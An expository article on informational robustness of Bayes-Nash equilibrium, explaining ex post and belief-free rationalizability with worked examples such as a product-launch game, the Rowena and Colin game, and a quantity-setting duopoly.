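# Informational robustness of Bayes-Nash equilibrium: predictions that hold whatever the players know

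## What is a Bayesian game, and why does its prediction depend on what the players know?

A prediction in game theory is informationally robust if it holds whatever the players know. Game theory studies decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide, such as firms setting prices, bidders in an auction or armies facing each other. To predict behaviour, an economist usually specifies who the players are, what each can do and what each outcome is worth to each of them. The economist then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If the players are unsure about something that matters, such as a rival's costs or the size of a market, the economist also has to specify what each player knows and believes about it. A model that includes this knowledge and these beliefs is a Bayesian game. Its equilibria can change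 when only the players' information changes, and outsiders rarely have good evidence about that information. Researchers on informational robustness therefore look for predictions that don't depend on it.

### The basic game

Bergemann and Morris (2017), in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, divide a game of incomplete information into two parts. The basic game lists the players, the actions open to each, the possible states of the world that bear on payoffs, and a payoff function for each player, which attaches a number to every combination of actions and state. It contains nothing about what anybody knows. All of that goes into the information structure, which they also call a type space. (Their earlier definition, in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (2016), put a shared probability distribution over the states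 into the basic game. The 2017 basic game has no probabilities in it at all.)

A firm has a new product and a supplier for its parts. The market is either good (state g) or bad (state b). The firm can Launch at full scale, run a small Pilot, or Drop the product. At the same time, the supplier can Stock the parts or Refuse. Each cell gives the firm's payoff and then the supplier's.

| Firm's action | g, Stock | g, Refuse | b, Stock | b, Refuse |
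|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Pilot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Drop | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |

A full launch pays only when the market is good and the supplier has parts in stock, while a pilot earns something in every case. The supplier wants to stock parts exactly when the firm chooses a full launch or a pilot, whether or not the market is good.

The firm's best action depends on its conjecture, which is its probability distribution over the state, the supplier's action and, once types are introduced below, what the supplier knows. Suppose the firm puts probability 0.7 on a good market with Stock, 0.1 on a good market with Refuse and 0.2 on a bad market with Stock. Launch earns 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 on average, Pilot earns 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.9, and Drop earns 0.9. Launch is therefore the best reply to this conjecture, meaning the action with the highest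 expected payoff. If the firm moves probability 0.1 from "good market, Stock" to "bad market, Stock", Launch falls to 1.8 while Pilot stays at 1.9, so Pilot becomes the best reply. In general, Launch earns three times the probability of a good market with Stock, and Pilot earns one plus the probability of Stock. Drop earns one less than Pilot under every conjecture, so it is never a best reply.

### Deleting actions when nobody is uncertain

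Suppose the market is good and this is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Each player then has to work out only what the other will do, which takes a few steps of reasoning.

1. The firm will not choose Drop, since Pilot earns more against Stock and against Refuse. Launch and Pilot both stay in play for now: Launch is a best reply if the firm thinks Stock at least 50% likely, Pilot if it thinks Stock no more than 50% likely. The supplier also keeps both actions, because Refuse is the right answer to Drop.
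2. A supplier who has worked out step 1 expects Launch or Pilot. Against either of them Stock earns 2 and Refuse earns 1, so Refuse goes.
3. A firm that has worked out step 2 expects Stock. Launch earns 3 and Pilot 2, so Pilot goes.

Only Launch and Stock are left. In each round of this procedure, the analyst removes every action that is not a best reply under any conjecture about the other players' surviving actions, and stops when there are none left to remove. Game theorists call the surviving actions rationalizable.

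Step 1 assumes only that the firm maximises its expected payoff. Step 2 also assumes that the supplier is certain of this, and step 3 that the firm is certain of the supplier's certainty. Continued indefinitely, these assumptions amount to common belief in rationality. In *Rationalizability in infinite, dynamic games with incomplete information*, Battigalli (2003) recounts that Tan and Werlang showed in 1988 that the rationalizable strategies are exactly those consistent with common belief in rationality.

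Rationalizability often leaves several actions possible. If two drivers each choose a side of the road, it rules out neither side, because either is sensible for a driver who expects the other to choose it too. Nash equilibrium also requires each player's expectations about the others to be correct, so it excludes the case in which the drivers guess differently and collide.

### Types, and what they encode

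If the market is not common knowledge, the firm needs a belief about the state. In most games it also needs a belief about what the other player believes, because the other player will act on those beliefs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought that the theory of such games had made little progress because this leads to an infinite regress. His example was two competing firms, each unsure of the other's costs and financial resources and of how much the other knows. Firm 1's choice depends on what it expects firm 2's payoffs to be, on what it thinks firm 2 expects firm 1's payoffs to be, and so on. Written out in full, the model has infinitely many layers of beliefs, and each layer after the first is a probability distribution over the distributions in the layer before it.

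Harsanyi summarized the whole sequence in one label, the player's type. In the example of the two firms, he imagines four chance moves before play begins. Two determine the firms' costs and resources, and two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees only its own pair of outcomes, and that pair is its type. Both firms know the odds of the chance moves. This assumes a common prior (one probability distribution from which every player's beliefs follow by conditioning), though Harsanyi later extended the theory to players without one. In the rewritten game, the players know all the rules, and the only thing they don't know is some of the earlier moves, as in poker. Game theory already had methods for such games.

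In current notation, an information structure gives each player i a set Tᵢ of types and each type tᵢ a belief πᵢ(· | tᵢ), which is a probability distribution over the state and the other players' types. Here are two information structures for the launch game.

- **Nobody informed.** The firm has one type and the supplier has one type. Each assigns probability 1/2 to g and 1/2 to b.
- **Firm informed.** The firm has a good-news type, certain of g, and a bad-news type, certain of b. The supplier has a single type, which assigns probability 1/2 to "the state is g and the firm is the good-news type" and 1/2 to "the state is b and the firm is the bad-news type".

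Each type has a full belief hierarchy, which consists of a belief about the state, a belief about the state and the other player's belief about it, and so on. The belief πᵢ gives the first-order belief about the state if we ignore the other player's type. If we instead replace each of the other player's types with its first-order belief, we get the second-order belief, and repeating this process gives the higher orders. If nobody is informed, both players give each state probability 1/2 and are certain that the other does too, at every level. If the firm is informed, it has two types and the supplier has one, and these three types determine all the infinite hierarchies. The supplier still gives g probability 1/2, but at the second order it is certain that the firm knows the state. The good-news type of the firm is certain of g and certain that the supplier gives g only probability 1/2.

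A type may also include something that directly affects payoffs. In *Game Theory*, Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025) write the state as a list θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ), where player i knows θᵢ, called player i's payoff type, and nobody knows θ₀. A firm's own production cost is the usual example of a payoff type. In the launch game, the market belongs to θ₀ because the basic game doesn't assume that the firm knows it. The firm learns the state only if the information structure reveals it.

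*Informational Robustness of Common Belief in Rationality* (Ziegler, 2021) distinguishes two ways economists interpret information structures. The first takes signals literally, as hard information the players received, such as the result of a market study a firm commissioned. The second, common among Harsanyi's successors, treats a type only as a way to represent a hierarchy of beliefs, without claiming that anyone received a signal. The mathematics is the same, but an assumption that sounds natural under one interpretation can be odd under the other. A common prior is natural in poker, because there is a moment before the deal when all players face the same odds. Battigalli objects that games of genuine incomplete information have no such moment, which makes a common prior much harder to accept there.

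### Bayes-Nash equilibrium in the launch game

A strategy σᵢ assigns an action to each of player i's types. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium every type's action is a best reply, given that type's beliefs and the other players' strategies. Written out, for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ,

Σ πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(σᵢ(tᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ Σ πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), θ),

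where both sums run over the states θ and the other players' types t₋ᵢ. So the conjecture of each type comes ready-made: its belief supplies the probabilities of states and types, and the others' strategies fill in the actions. Another way to see the definition is to treat every type as a separate player and look for an ordinary Nash equilibrium among them. The launch game with an informed firm then has three players.

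If nobody is informed, the firm does not choose Drop, because Pilot always earns it one more. The supplier therefore expects Launch or Pilot and chooses Stock, which earns it 2 instead of 1. Given Stock, Launch earns the firm 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5 and Pilot earns it 2, so the firm chooses Pilot. The only equilibrium is Pilot and Stock.

If the firm sees the state, the same first two steps show that neither type of the firm chooses Drop and that the supplier stocks. The good-news type gets 3 from Launch and 2 from Pilot, so it launches. The bad-news type gets 0 from Launch and 2 from Pilot, so it pilots. This is again the only equilibrium. The firm's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.5, and the supplier still gets 2.

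In this second equilibrium, the supplier is right about the firm's strategy but still expects a launch with probability 1/2, although the launch is certain in a good market. Equilibrium requires correct conjectures about rules of behaviour, as Battigalli points out, but a player with mistaken beliefs about the state can still be wrong about how likely an action is.

In the launch game, the supplier's payoffs do not depend on the market, so the firm has no reason to care what the supplier believes about the market. Battigalli and colleagues work through a game where beliefs about beliefs do matter. Rowena chooses Up or Down, Colin chooses Left or Right, and the payoffs (hers first) come from one of two tables, α or β. Rowena knows which table applies, but Colin does not.

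| Rowena's action | α, Left | α, Right | β, Left | β, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

In table α, Rowena plays Up whatever Colin does. Colin knows this, so he plays Right if he thinks α is more likely and Left if he thinks β is more likely. In table β, Rowena wants to play Up against Left and Down against Right, so her choice depends on which table she thinks Colin considers more likely, even though she knows it is β. If she is certain that he favors α, she plays Down, and if she is certain that he favors β, she plays Up. If she thinks he is equally likely to give α probability 3/4 or 1/3, she expects Right half the time. Down then earns 1 on average and Up earns 1/2, so she plays Down. She would switch to Up if her probability that Colin favors α fell below 1/3. Her choice can therefore change with her second-order belief,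 which is her belief about Colin's belief, even when the payoffs and her knowledge of them stay the same.

### The analyst's difficulty

A Bayesian game has two parts, the basic game and the information structure. An outsider has a fair chance of learning the basic game, since contracts and accounts contain a good deal of information about payoffs. The information structure is harder to learn because it is in the players' minds. Bergemann and Morris (2013) write in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* that it "does not necessarily have an observable counterpart" and that outcomes are very sensitive to it.

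According to *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025), an analyst can get the players' information wrong in two ways. The analyst may misidentify their belief hierarchies, or may get every hierarchy right but miss a correlating device, such as a coin toss that two players both see. The toss tells neither player anything about the state or the other's beliefs, but it lets them coordinate their actions. The analyst can miss it because different types can share one hierarchy, and the hierarchies alone do not determine how those types are correlated across players.

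Applied work mostly settles by assumption what the players know. For tractability, economists often assume exactly one type for each payoff type, which Battigalli criticizes as a strong, unstated restriction on belief hierarchies. He writes that the specification of types "is hardly related to the fundamentals" of the economic problem, yet it may determine the equilibrium outcomes. The firm-informed structure above, for example, looks like a modest assumption about the firm, but it also makes the supplier certain that the firm knows the state.

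Suppose an analyst has every number in the launch table and knows that the players initially regard the two markets as equally likely. The analyst wants to forecast what the firm does if the market is in fact good. If nobody is informed, the firm certainly pilots. If the firm sees the state, it certainly launches. Learning that the firm commissioned a market study would not be enough to settle the forecast. If the firm expects Stock, it launches only if it thinks the probability of a good market is at least 2/3. It therefore launches after a favourable report from a study that is right 80% of the time in either state, but if the study is right only 60% of the time, it pilots whatever the report. The analyst would have to know how accurate the study was and, in a game like Rowena's, what the other player believed about it. Without that information, the analyst has no basis for choosing between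 the two forecasts.

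## What can happen in some equilibrium under some information structure?

An analyst with no basis for choosing between forecasts can still list them all. For the launch game, one list would contain every action that the firm takes in some Bayes-Nash equilibrium under some information structure, and a second list would do the same for the supplier. In equilibrium, a player never takes an action missing from their list, whatever the players know. The analyst can't check every information structure, because there are infinitely many. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, mention that one could instead study a single universal type space, which contains every possible belief hierarchy, but they knew of no successful direct application of this approach. They proved, however, that the analyst can compute both lists from the basic game alone, by a form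 of iterated deletion.

### Deletion when the state is uncertain

When the state is uncertain, a conjecture must cover θ₀ and the other players' payoff types, θ₋ᵢ, as well as their actions. The analyst now deletes pairs of a payoff type and an action, because an action can make sense for a firm with low costs but not for one with high costs.

The set Aᵢ contains player i's actions, and Rᵢⁿ(θᵢ) contains those that remain after n rounds of the procedure below if the player's payoff type is θᵢ.

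1. At the start every action is in play, so Rᵢ⁰(θᵢ) = Aᵢ.
2. In round n, the analyst keeps action aᵢ for payoff type θᵢ if it is a best reply to at least one conjecture μ over θ₀, the others' payoff types and the others' actions. The conjecture may put weight on another player j having payoff type θⱼ and choosing aⱼ only if aⱼ is in Rⱼⁿ⁻¹(θⱼ).
3. The procedure ends when a round removes nothing. The actions left for θᵢ form the set Rᵢ*(θᵢ), and these are the ex post rationalizable actions.

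The condition in step 2 is the only limit on conjectures. A player may be certain of the wrong state, or may expect the others' actions to vary with θ₀ even though nobody in the basic game knows θ₀.

With finitely many payoff types and actions, the procedure must end, since every round except the last removes at least one pair. It also leaves every payoff type with at least one action. Given any conjecture that puts weight only on pairs still in play, each payoff type has a best reply. The same conjecture was available in every earlier round, since pairs are only ever removed, so no round so far has removed that best reply.

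In the launch game, neither player has a private payoff type, so the firm and the supplier each have one set of actions.

1. Drop goes in round 1, because it is never a best reply, while Launch and Pilot stay. For the supplier, all that matters is the probability q that the firm launches or pilots. Stock earns 2q and Refuse earns q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Refuse is the better action if q is below 3/4, and it stays too.
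2. In round 2 the supplier can no longer put any weight on Drop, so q = 1. Stock earns 2 and Refuse earns 1, and Refuse goes.
3. In round 3 the firm has to be certain of Stock, but it may still attach any probability p to a good market. Launch is a best reply if p is at least 2/3 and Pilot if p is at most 2/3, so nothing goes and the procedure ends.

The surviving actions are {Launch, Pilot} for the firm and {Stock} for the supplier. When it was common knowledge that the market was good, p had to be 1 and Pilot was eliminated in the third round. Here, the basic game does not determine p.

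Payoff types matter in the game between Rowena and Colin. The first round eliminates Down for the Rowena who knows that the table is α, because Up is better for her whatever Colin does. Both actions survive for the Rowena who knows that it is β, and for Colin. In the second round, Colin must believe that Rowena plays Up in α, so Right earns him his probability of α and Left earns him his probability of β. Each remaining action is best for some belief, so the procedure ends. The analyst can predict that Rowena plays Up in α, but can't predict what she does in β or what Colin does.

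### Why the term is "ex post"

The analyst can also run each round without using conjectures. A mixed action chooses among a player's actions at random, with fixed probabilities. Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive Epistemology and Solution Concepts for Games with Asymmetric Information*, explain that the analyst deletes aᵢ for payoff type θᵢ exactly when some mixed action earns θᵢ strictly more than aᵢ in every state and against every combination of the others' payoff types and actions still in play. This extends a result that Pearce proved in 1984 for games without uncertainty. The comparison is "ex post" because the analyst makes it as if the state and everyone else's choices were already known.

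One half of the equivalence is easy to prove. If a mixed action earns more than aᵢ in every case, it also earns more on average under any conjecture. At least one action in the mixture must then earn more than aᵢ under that conjecture, so aᵢ is never a best reply.

For the other half, suppose that no mixed action beats aᵢ in every case still in play, and consider a game between player i and an adversary. Player i picks a mixed action, the adversary picks one of the cases, and player i receives from the adversary what the mixed action earns in that case minus what aᵢ earns. By our supposition, player i cannot guarantee more than zero. The minimax theorem holds for any finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the adversary can randomize over the cases in a way that gives player i zero or less on average, whatever player i picks. This randomization is a probability distribution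 over states, payoff types and actions, which makes it a conjecture. Since no action earns more than aᵢ under this conjecture, aᵢ is a best reply to it and stays in play.

An action is eliminated only if a single mixed action does better in every case. Suppose the supplier always stocks, and the firm can launch a premium product, which earns 3 in a good market and nothing in a bad one, or a budget product, which earns 3 in a bad market and nothing in a good one. It can also run a pilot, which earns 2 in both. A firm that knows the market never runs the pilot. But a firm that thinks the two markets equally likely expects 1.5 from either launch and 2 from the pilot, so Pilot is ex post rationalizable. If the pilot earned only 1, it would be eliminated, because flipping a coin between the two launches gives an expected 1.5 in each market, even though neither launch on its own beats the pilot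 in both.

For this reason, Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid the name "ex post rationalizability". To them it suggests finding the rationalizable actions separately for each state, as if that state were common knowledge, and then combining the results. That method would miss the pilot that earns 2. It gives a subset of the ex post rationalizable actions, sometimes a strict one.

### The formula

To keep payoff types apart from information, write each type in an information structure Y as a pair (θᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is a signal from a set Yᵢ. The formula is

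Rᵢ*(θᵢ) = ⋃ { σᵢ(θᵢ, yᵢ) },

where the union runs over all information structures Y, all Bayes-Nash equilibria σ of the game with that structure, and all signals yᵢ in Yᵢ. On the right is the list that the analyst wanted, with every action that payoff type θᵢ takes in some equilibrium under some information structure. On the left is the outcome of the deletion procedure. To compute it, the analyst tests one action at a time, and in a finite game each test is a linear program, a routine kind of calculation that a computer can do quickly.

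The proof shows that equilibrium actions always survive deletion and that every surviving action belongs to some equilibrium.

#### Every equilibrium action survives

The claim is that, for any information structure and any equilibrium σ, the equilibrium action of every type (θᵢ, yᵢ) of every player is still in Rᵢⁿ(θᵢ) after each round n. This is true before the first round because no action has been eliminated yet.

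Suppose that the claim holds after round n, and consider a type (θᵢ, yᵢ). Its belief about the others' types, together with their strategies, gives it the conjecture

μ(θ₀, θ₋ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Σ πᵢ(θ₀, θ₋ᵢ, y₋ᵢ | θᵢ, yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the signals y₋ᵢ at which the others' strategies lead to the actions a₋ᵢ. If μ puts weight on player j having payoff type θⱼ and choosing aⱼ, then some type of player j with that payoff type plays aⱼ in the equilibrium. By assumption aⱼ is still in play for θⱼ after round n. So the conjecture meets the condition for round n + 1. In equilibrium σᵢ(θᵢ, yᵢ) is a best reply to it, and the action survives round n + 1 as well. By induction it survives every round.

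The same argument covers equilibria in which players randomize. A type randomizes only among best replies to the same conjecture, so every action it might choose survives.

The induction relies on every type choosing a best reply, even a type that nobody else thinks likely. The definition of equilibrium here requires this, since every type has a belief, but some ways of writing down an information structure leave gaps. Suppose each player derives beliefs from a subjective prior. The supplier might attach probability to a type of the firm that the firm itself had ruled out, so the firm's prior wouldn't determine what that type believes. If the analyst let such a type do anything, it could choose Drop, the supplier could expect Drop, and Refuse would again be possible. Bergemann and Morris exclude this with an explicit assumption about which signals players think possible, and they credit Aumann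 (1974) with pointing out that something of the kind is necessary.

#### Every surviving action is an equilibrium action

For the converse, it helps to describe the surviving sets without mentioning rounds. Take a set of actions Fᵢ(θᵢ) for every player and payoff type. Call these sets self-supporting if each Fᵢ(θᵢ) consists of exactly those actions that are best replies for θᵢ to some conjecture that puts weight only on actions in the others' sets. The surviving sets Rᵢ*(θᵢ) are self-supporting because the last round of deletion removed nothing. They are also the largest such sets. Every action in a self-supporting collection survives round 1 because it has a supporting conjecture. That conjecture is still available in round 2 because the actions it puts weight on have survived too, and the same argument applies to every later round. Smaller self-supporting collections can exist. When two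 drivers each choose a side of the road, "both on the left" is one, although deletion removes neither side.

So each surviving action has a supporting conjecture over surviving actions, and from these conjectures one can build an information structure directly.

1. Give player i one signal for each action, so that Yᵢ = Aᵢ.
2. For each payoff type θᵢ and each surviving action aᵢ, choose a conjecture over surviving pairs to which aᵢ is a best reply. Make it the belief of type (θᵢ, aᵢ), reading "player j chooses aⱼ" as "player j received the signal aⱼ".
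3. Let every type that received a signal for a surviving action take that action.

Following the signals is an equilibrium. If the others follow their signals, type (θᵢ, aᵢ)'s belief about their signals is also its belief about their actions, so its overall conjecture is the one chosen in step 2. Since aᵢ is a best reply to that conjecture, the type is willing to follow its signal.

The signals for deleted actions still need to be handled. In the Rowena game, one type of Rowena knows that the table is α and has the signal Down. She can't follow her signal in equilibrium, but the equilibrium must still assign her a best reply. The simplest remedy is to give her the same belief and action as a surviving type with the same payoff type. No other type assigns her positive probability, so this doesn't change anyone else's best replies. Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid the problem by including only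 the types that correspond to surviving pairs. Ziegler uses a signal for every action, as above.

The full construction for the Rowena game looks like this.

| Type | What the type is certain of | Action | Payoff from it | Payoff from the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowena, α, signal Up | Colin has signal Left | Up | 4 | 3 |
| Rowena, α, signal Down (a copy) | Colin has signal Left | Up | 4 | 3 |
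| Rowena, β, signal Up | Colin has signal Left | Up | 1 | 0 |
| Rowena, β, signal Down | Colin has signal Right | Down | 2 | 0 |
| Colin, signal Left | The table is β and Rowena has signal Up | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Colin, signal Right | The table is α and Rowena has signal Up | Right | 1 | 0 |

In general, every surviving action appears somewhere in this one equilibrium, because the construction covers all surviving actions of all payoff types and players at once. Although the formula takes a union over infinitely many structures, one equilibrium of a single structure with as many signals as actions already gives the whole set. The launch game doesn't need the construction, since the structure in which the firm sees the market has an equilibrium that includes Launch, Pilot and Stock.

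### Two objections to the construction

The beliefs in the table are inconsistent with any common prior that gives positive probability to the Rowena who knows that the table is β and has the signal Down. She is certain that Colin has the signal Right, but a Colin with that signal is certain that the table is α. The formula allows such combinations of beliefs, and requiring a common prior gives a smaller set in some games.

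Another possible complaint is that some of the types look contrived. The construction may produce two types of a player who have the same payoffs and the same beliefs about everyone's payoffs, yet act differently. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The payoffs are common knowledge. With one type for each player, there is no equilibrium without randomizing, because the loser would always want to switch. With two signals for each player, Heads and Tails, there is an equilibrium in which players show the side named by their signal. The matching player is certain that the opponent has the same signal, and the opponent is certain that the matching player has the other one. A player's two signals differ only in what the player expects the other to do.

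The formula does not need such types in most two-player games where each player has at least two payoff types. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that, for almost all of these games, the analyst can obtain the same set from types who all differ in what they believe about the opponent's payoff type. "Almost all" means that every region of the space of possible payoffs, however small, contains a smaller region with no exceptions. The result does not cover matching pennies, where each player has only one payoff type. Battigalli and Siniscalchi were not convinced that an analyst interested in robustness should exclude types of this kind, since they knew of no application that explicitly did so.

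### What the analyst can predict

A robust prediction is a statement that is true of everything in the union. In the launch game, "the supplier stocks the parts" and "the firm does not drop the product" are robust. Together, they imply that the supplier earns exactly 2 in every equilibrium under every information structure. "The firm launches" and "the firm pilots" are not robust.

The analyst can therefore use the set to reject the model but not to confirm it. The analyst learns nothing about whether the model is right from seeing the firm launch, because the model allows a launch. But if the firm drops the product, either the payoffs in the table are wrong or the players are not in equilibrium, because no private information, such as a secret market study, could explain that choice within the model.

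An analyst can predict only that the firm will launch or pilot, whether the market is good or bad, because the firm's payoff type contains no information about the market and the firm may believe anything about it. A firm can be certain that the market is good when it is bad, launch, and earn nothing. Since the supplier always stocks, a pilot earns 2 for certain, so a firm in equilibrium never *expects* to earn less than 2. But an analyst can't conclude from this that the firm will actually earn at least 2.

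The set also doesn't show how likely each action is. If it contains two actions, they need not be equally likely, and the set would be the same whether firms launched in 1% of cases or 99%. To say anything about frequencies, the analyst would need to know how often each type occurs, which is part of the information structure.

The formula also doesn't describe which actions go together. It gives a separate list of actions for each player and payoff type, but the combinations can matter as much as the lists. Battigalli shows this with two firms that choose how much to produce, where firm 1 doesn't know firm 2's cost. In a version with numbers, the price is 14 minus total output, firm 1's cost per unit is 2, and firm 2's is between 1 and 3. To find its best output, a firm subtracts its own cost per unit and the output it expects from its rival from 14, then halves the result.

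Textbook models of this situation specify firm 1's belief about firm 2's cost and assume that this belief is common knowledge. Firm 2 can then work out what firm 1 will produce, and it chooses its best reply. Firm 1 produces between 3.67 and 4.33 units, depending on its belief. If firm 2's cost is 1, it produces between 4.33 and 4.67 units, and it produces less when firm 1 produces more. Total output is never more than 8.67.

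Under iterated deletion, the range for each firm is the same as in the textbook model. Firm 1 produces between 3.67 and 4.33, and a firm 2 with a cost of 1 produces between 4.33 and 4.67. But every combination within these ranges can now occur, including 4.33 together with 4.67, for a total of 9. This happens if firm 2 has low costs but firm 1 is certain they are high, while firm 2 is certain that firm 1 knows they are low. Each firm then wrongly expects the other to hold back, so both produce a lot. The possible outcomes form a rectangle, and the textbook model covers only a parallelogram inside it, so an analyst who used that model would have the right range for each firm but would be wrong about the market as a whole.

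Such a combination can occur only if types meet even though at least one of them thought the meeting impossible. An analyst who considers that too extreme has to make an assumption about information, specifically about how the players' beliefs relate to the truth or to one another.

### Union and intersection

The formula takes a union over information structures, so it gives the behaviour that can occur in some equilibrium under *some* information structure. "Valid whatever the players know" can also describe behaviour that is an equilibrium under *every* information structure, which an analyst would find by taking an intersection instead.

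The usual concept for the intersection is ex post equilibrium. It assigns an action to each payoff type so that, in every state, each player's action is a best reply to the others' actions. It remains an equilibrium whatever information the players have, because an action that is best in each state is also best on average, whatever probabilities the player attaches to the states. In *Belief Free Incomplete Information Games*, a 2007 working paper, Bergemann and Morris treat ex post equilibrium and a version of rationalizability as separate solution concepts that do not depend on beliefs, and study how they are related.

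Many games have no ex post equilibrium. In the launch game, the firm would need one action that is best against Stock in both markets, but Launch is best only in the good market and Pilot only in the bad one. The Rowena game has none either, because Colin would have to play Right if the table is α and Left if it is β, without knowing which it is. The union, however, is never empty, because deletion always leaves every payoff type at least one action.

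Even when an ex post equilibrium exists, it may be a poor guide to what will happen. For the two drivers, keeping left is an equilibrium whatever they know, and so is keeping right. An analyst who finds the left-hand equilibrium has shown that nothing the drivers could learn about payoffs would break it, but has not shown that they will keep left, so seeing a driver on the right would not refute the result. A robust prediction in the sense of the formula holds in every equilibrium, so an observation can refute it.

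The two approaches agree if deletion leaves exactly one action for each payoff type. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that these actions must then form an ex post equilibrium. If a player is certain of the state and expects everyone else to take their surviving action, the player has a best reply, which must survive deletion and so must be the player's own surviving action. This holds for every player in every state. The prediction is then as strong as possible, with a single action for each payoff type whatever the players know.

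### Who proved it, and what they called it

Ziegler credits the deletion procedure for uncertain states to Battigalli's 1999 working paper, *Rationalizability in Incomplete Information Games*. In his 2003 article on infinite and dynamic games, Battigalli stressed that the procedure depends only on the "fundamentals" of the economic model. He also reported that it yields all the equilibrium outcomes of all the Bayesian games that can be built on a basic game, a result he credited to his joint work with Siniscalchi.

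Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove the two halves of the argument as separate propositions in that joint paper. They present the result as an extension of one that Brandenburger and Dekel published in 1987 for games without uncertainty about payoffs, and they also allow the analyst to restrict the players' beliefs. Their propositions are for two players whose payoff types together make up the whole state. To include a θ₀ that nobody knows, they suggest adding a dummy player whose payoff never changes and whose "type" is θ₀.

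Bergemann and Morris (2017) mainly study players who start with some known information and may learn more. Near the end, they observe that if one places no restrictions on how the new beliefs relate to the old ones, the original information becomes irrelevant. The actions players can then take in equilibrium are those that survive a simple deletion procedure, which they call ex post rationalizability. They define the procedure in full but state the equivalence without a separate proof.

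In 2022, Ziegler wrote the result as an explicit union in a model with both θ₀ and payoff types, and described it as establishing what Bergemann and Morris had conjectured. He cites Battigalli and Siniscalchi's 2003 propositions for a more general version with belief restrictions. The formula is the special case without restrictions, so most of the credit belongs to them. Ziegler's own contribution is mainly a companion formula that starts from common belief in rationality instead of equilibrium.

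The term "belief-free rationalizability" has two meanings. Ziegler uses it for the procedure described here, in which a conjecture may put weight on any state. Bergemann and Morris use it for a more demanding procedure, in which a type's conjecture may put weight only on states and types that it already considers possible. The two differ in the launch game for a firm whose original information makes it certain that the market is good. In Bergemann and Morris's sense, only Launch is belief-free rationalizable for this firm, because the supplier will stock and the firm rules out a bad market. In Ziegler's sense, Pilot is also belief-free rationalizable, because the procedure does not depend on what the firm is certain of. The two meanings coincide if every player knows only their own payoff type and considers every combination of the others' payoff types possible. Bergemann and Morris used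 the idea in this setting in their earlier work on designing auctions and other mechanisms.

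## What if the analyst already knows part of what the players know?

The union formula covers every information structure, including many that an analyst has good reason to exclude. In the launch game, the analyst may know that the firm has read a court ruling banning the product, so the firm is certain that the market is bad. The analyst can then take the union over only the structures that fit this fact, which may leave fewer possible actions. The analyst can restrict the structures either by starting from a particular one and letting the players receive extra signals, or by leaving the structure open but limiting what the players may believe about the state when they choose.

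### Adding signals to a known structure

Bergemann and Morris start from an information structure in which each type tᵢ has a belief πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ). Their basic game has no separate payoff types, so tᵢ stands for everything player i knows at the start. Each player i then observes an additional signal sᵢ from a set Sᵢ. Player i believes that the signals s = (s₁, …, sₙ) arise with probability φᵢ(s | t, θ) if the types are t and the state is θ. Bergemann and Morris call the signal sets and these probabilities together an expansion. A strategy in the expanded game assigns an action σᵢ(tᵢ, sᵢ) to each type-signal pair.

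Giving the firm a market study expands the structure in which nobody is informed. The firm may think that the study is right 80% of the time while the supplier thinks it is worthless. The definition of an expansion doesn't require them to agree, though an analyst could add that requirement by assuming a common prior.

It does include one condition, the support assumption. The other players must give probability zero to type tᵢ receiving any signal outside Sᵢ(tᵢ), the set of signals that tᵢ thinks it might receive. Otherwise the supplier might again expect a type of the firm that the firm had ruled out, and Bayes' rule would not determine that type's beliefs.

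### What a signal can change

By Bayes' rule, the probability that type tᵢ attaches to a state θ, types t₋ᵢ and signals s₋ᵢ after it receives sᵢ is proportional to

πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) · φᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ | t, θ).

If the first factor is zero, the product is zero for every signal. A firm that is certain the market is bad will conclude that a favourable report is wrong.

As long as the first factor is positive, however small, the right signal can raise it to almost anything. Suppose the firm gives a good market a probability of only 0.01. A favourable report raises this to 0.9 if the firm thinks that such reports always appear in good markets and only once in 891 cases in bad ones. The study doesn't actually need to be this accurate, because φᵢ is only the firm's opinion of it. More generally, a signal with probability proportional to μ/π moves a type from belief π to any belief μ that gives positive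 probability only where π does. In the lecture slides *Informational Robustness and Solution Concepts*, Morris (2017) summarizes the intuition that signals can't make a player think possible what the original type ruled out, but can otherwise change beliefs in any way.

### Belief-free rationalizability

The analyst should track what each type thinks possible and ignore the exact probabilities. Belief-free rationalizability does this by deleting actions separately for each type tᵢ.

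1. At the start, every action is in play for every type.
2. In each round, the analyst keeps action aᵢ for type tᵢ if it is a best reply to some conjecture μ over the state, the others' types and the others' actions. The conjecture may put weight on player j having type tⱼ and choosing aⱼ only if aⱼ is still in play for tⱼ. It may put weight on a state θ and types t₋ᵢ only if πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) > 0.
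3. The procedure ends when a round removes nothing. Write Bᵢ(tᵢ) for the actions left.

Bᵢ(tᵢ) is never empty, for the same reason as in the unrestricted procedure.

If a firm is certain that the market is bad, the first round leaves only Pilot, because Launch earns nothing, Pilot earns at least 1, and Drop is never a best reply. A firm that gives a good market probability 0.01 can launch or pilot, just like a firm that gives it probability 1/2, because both think the same two states are possible.

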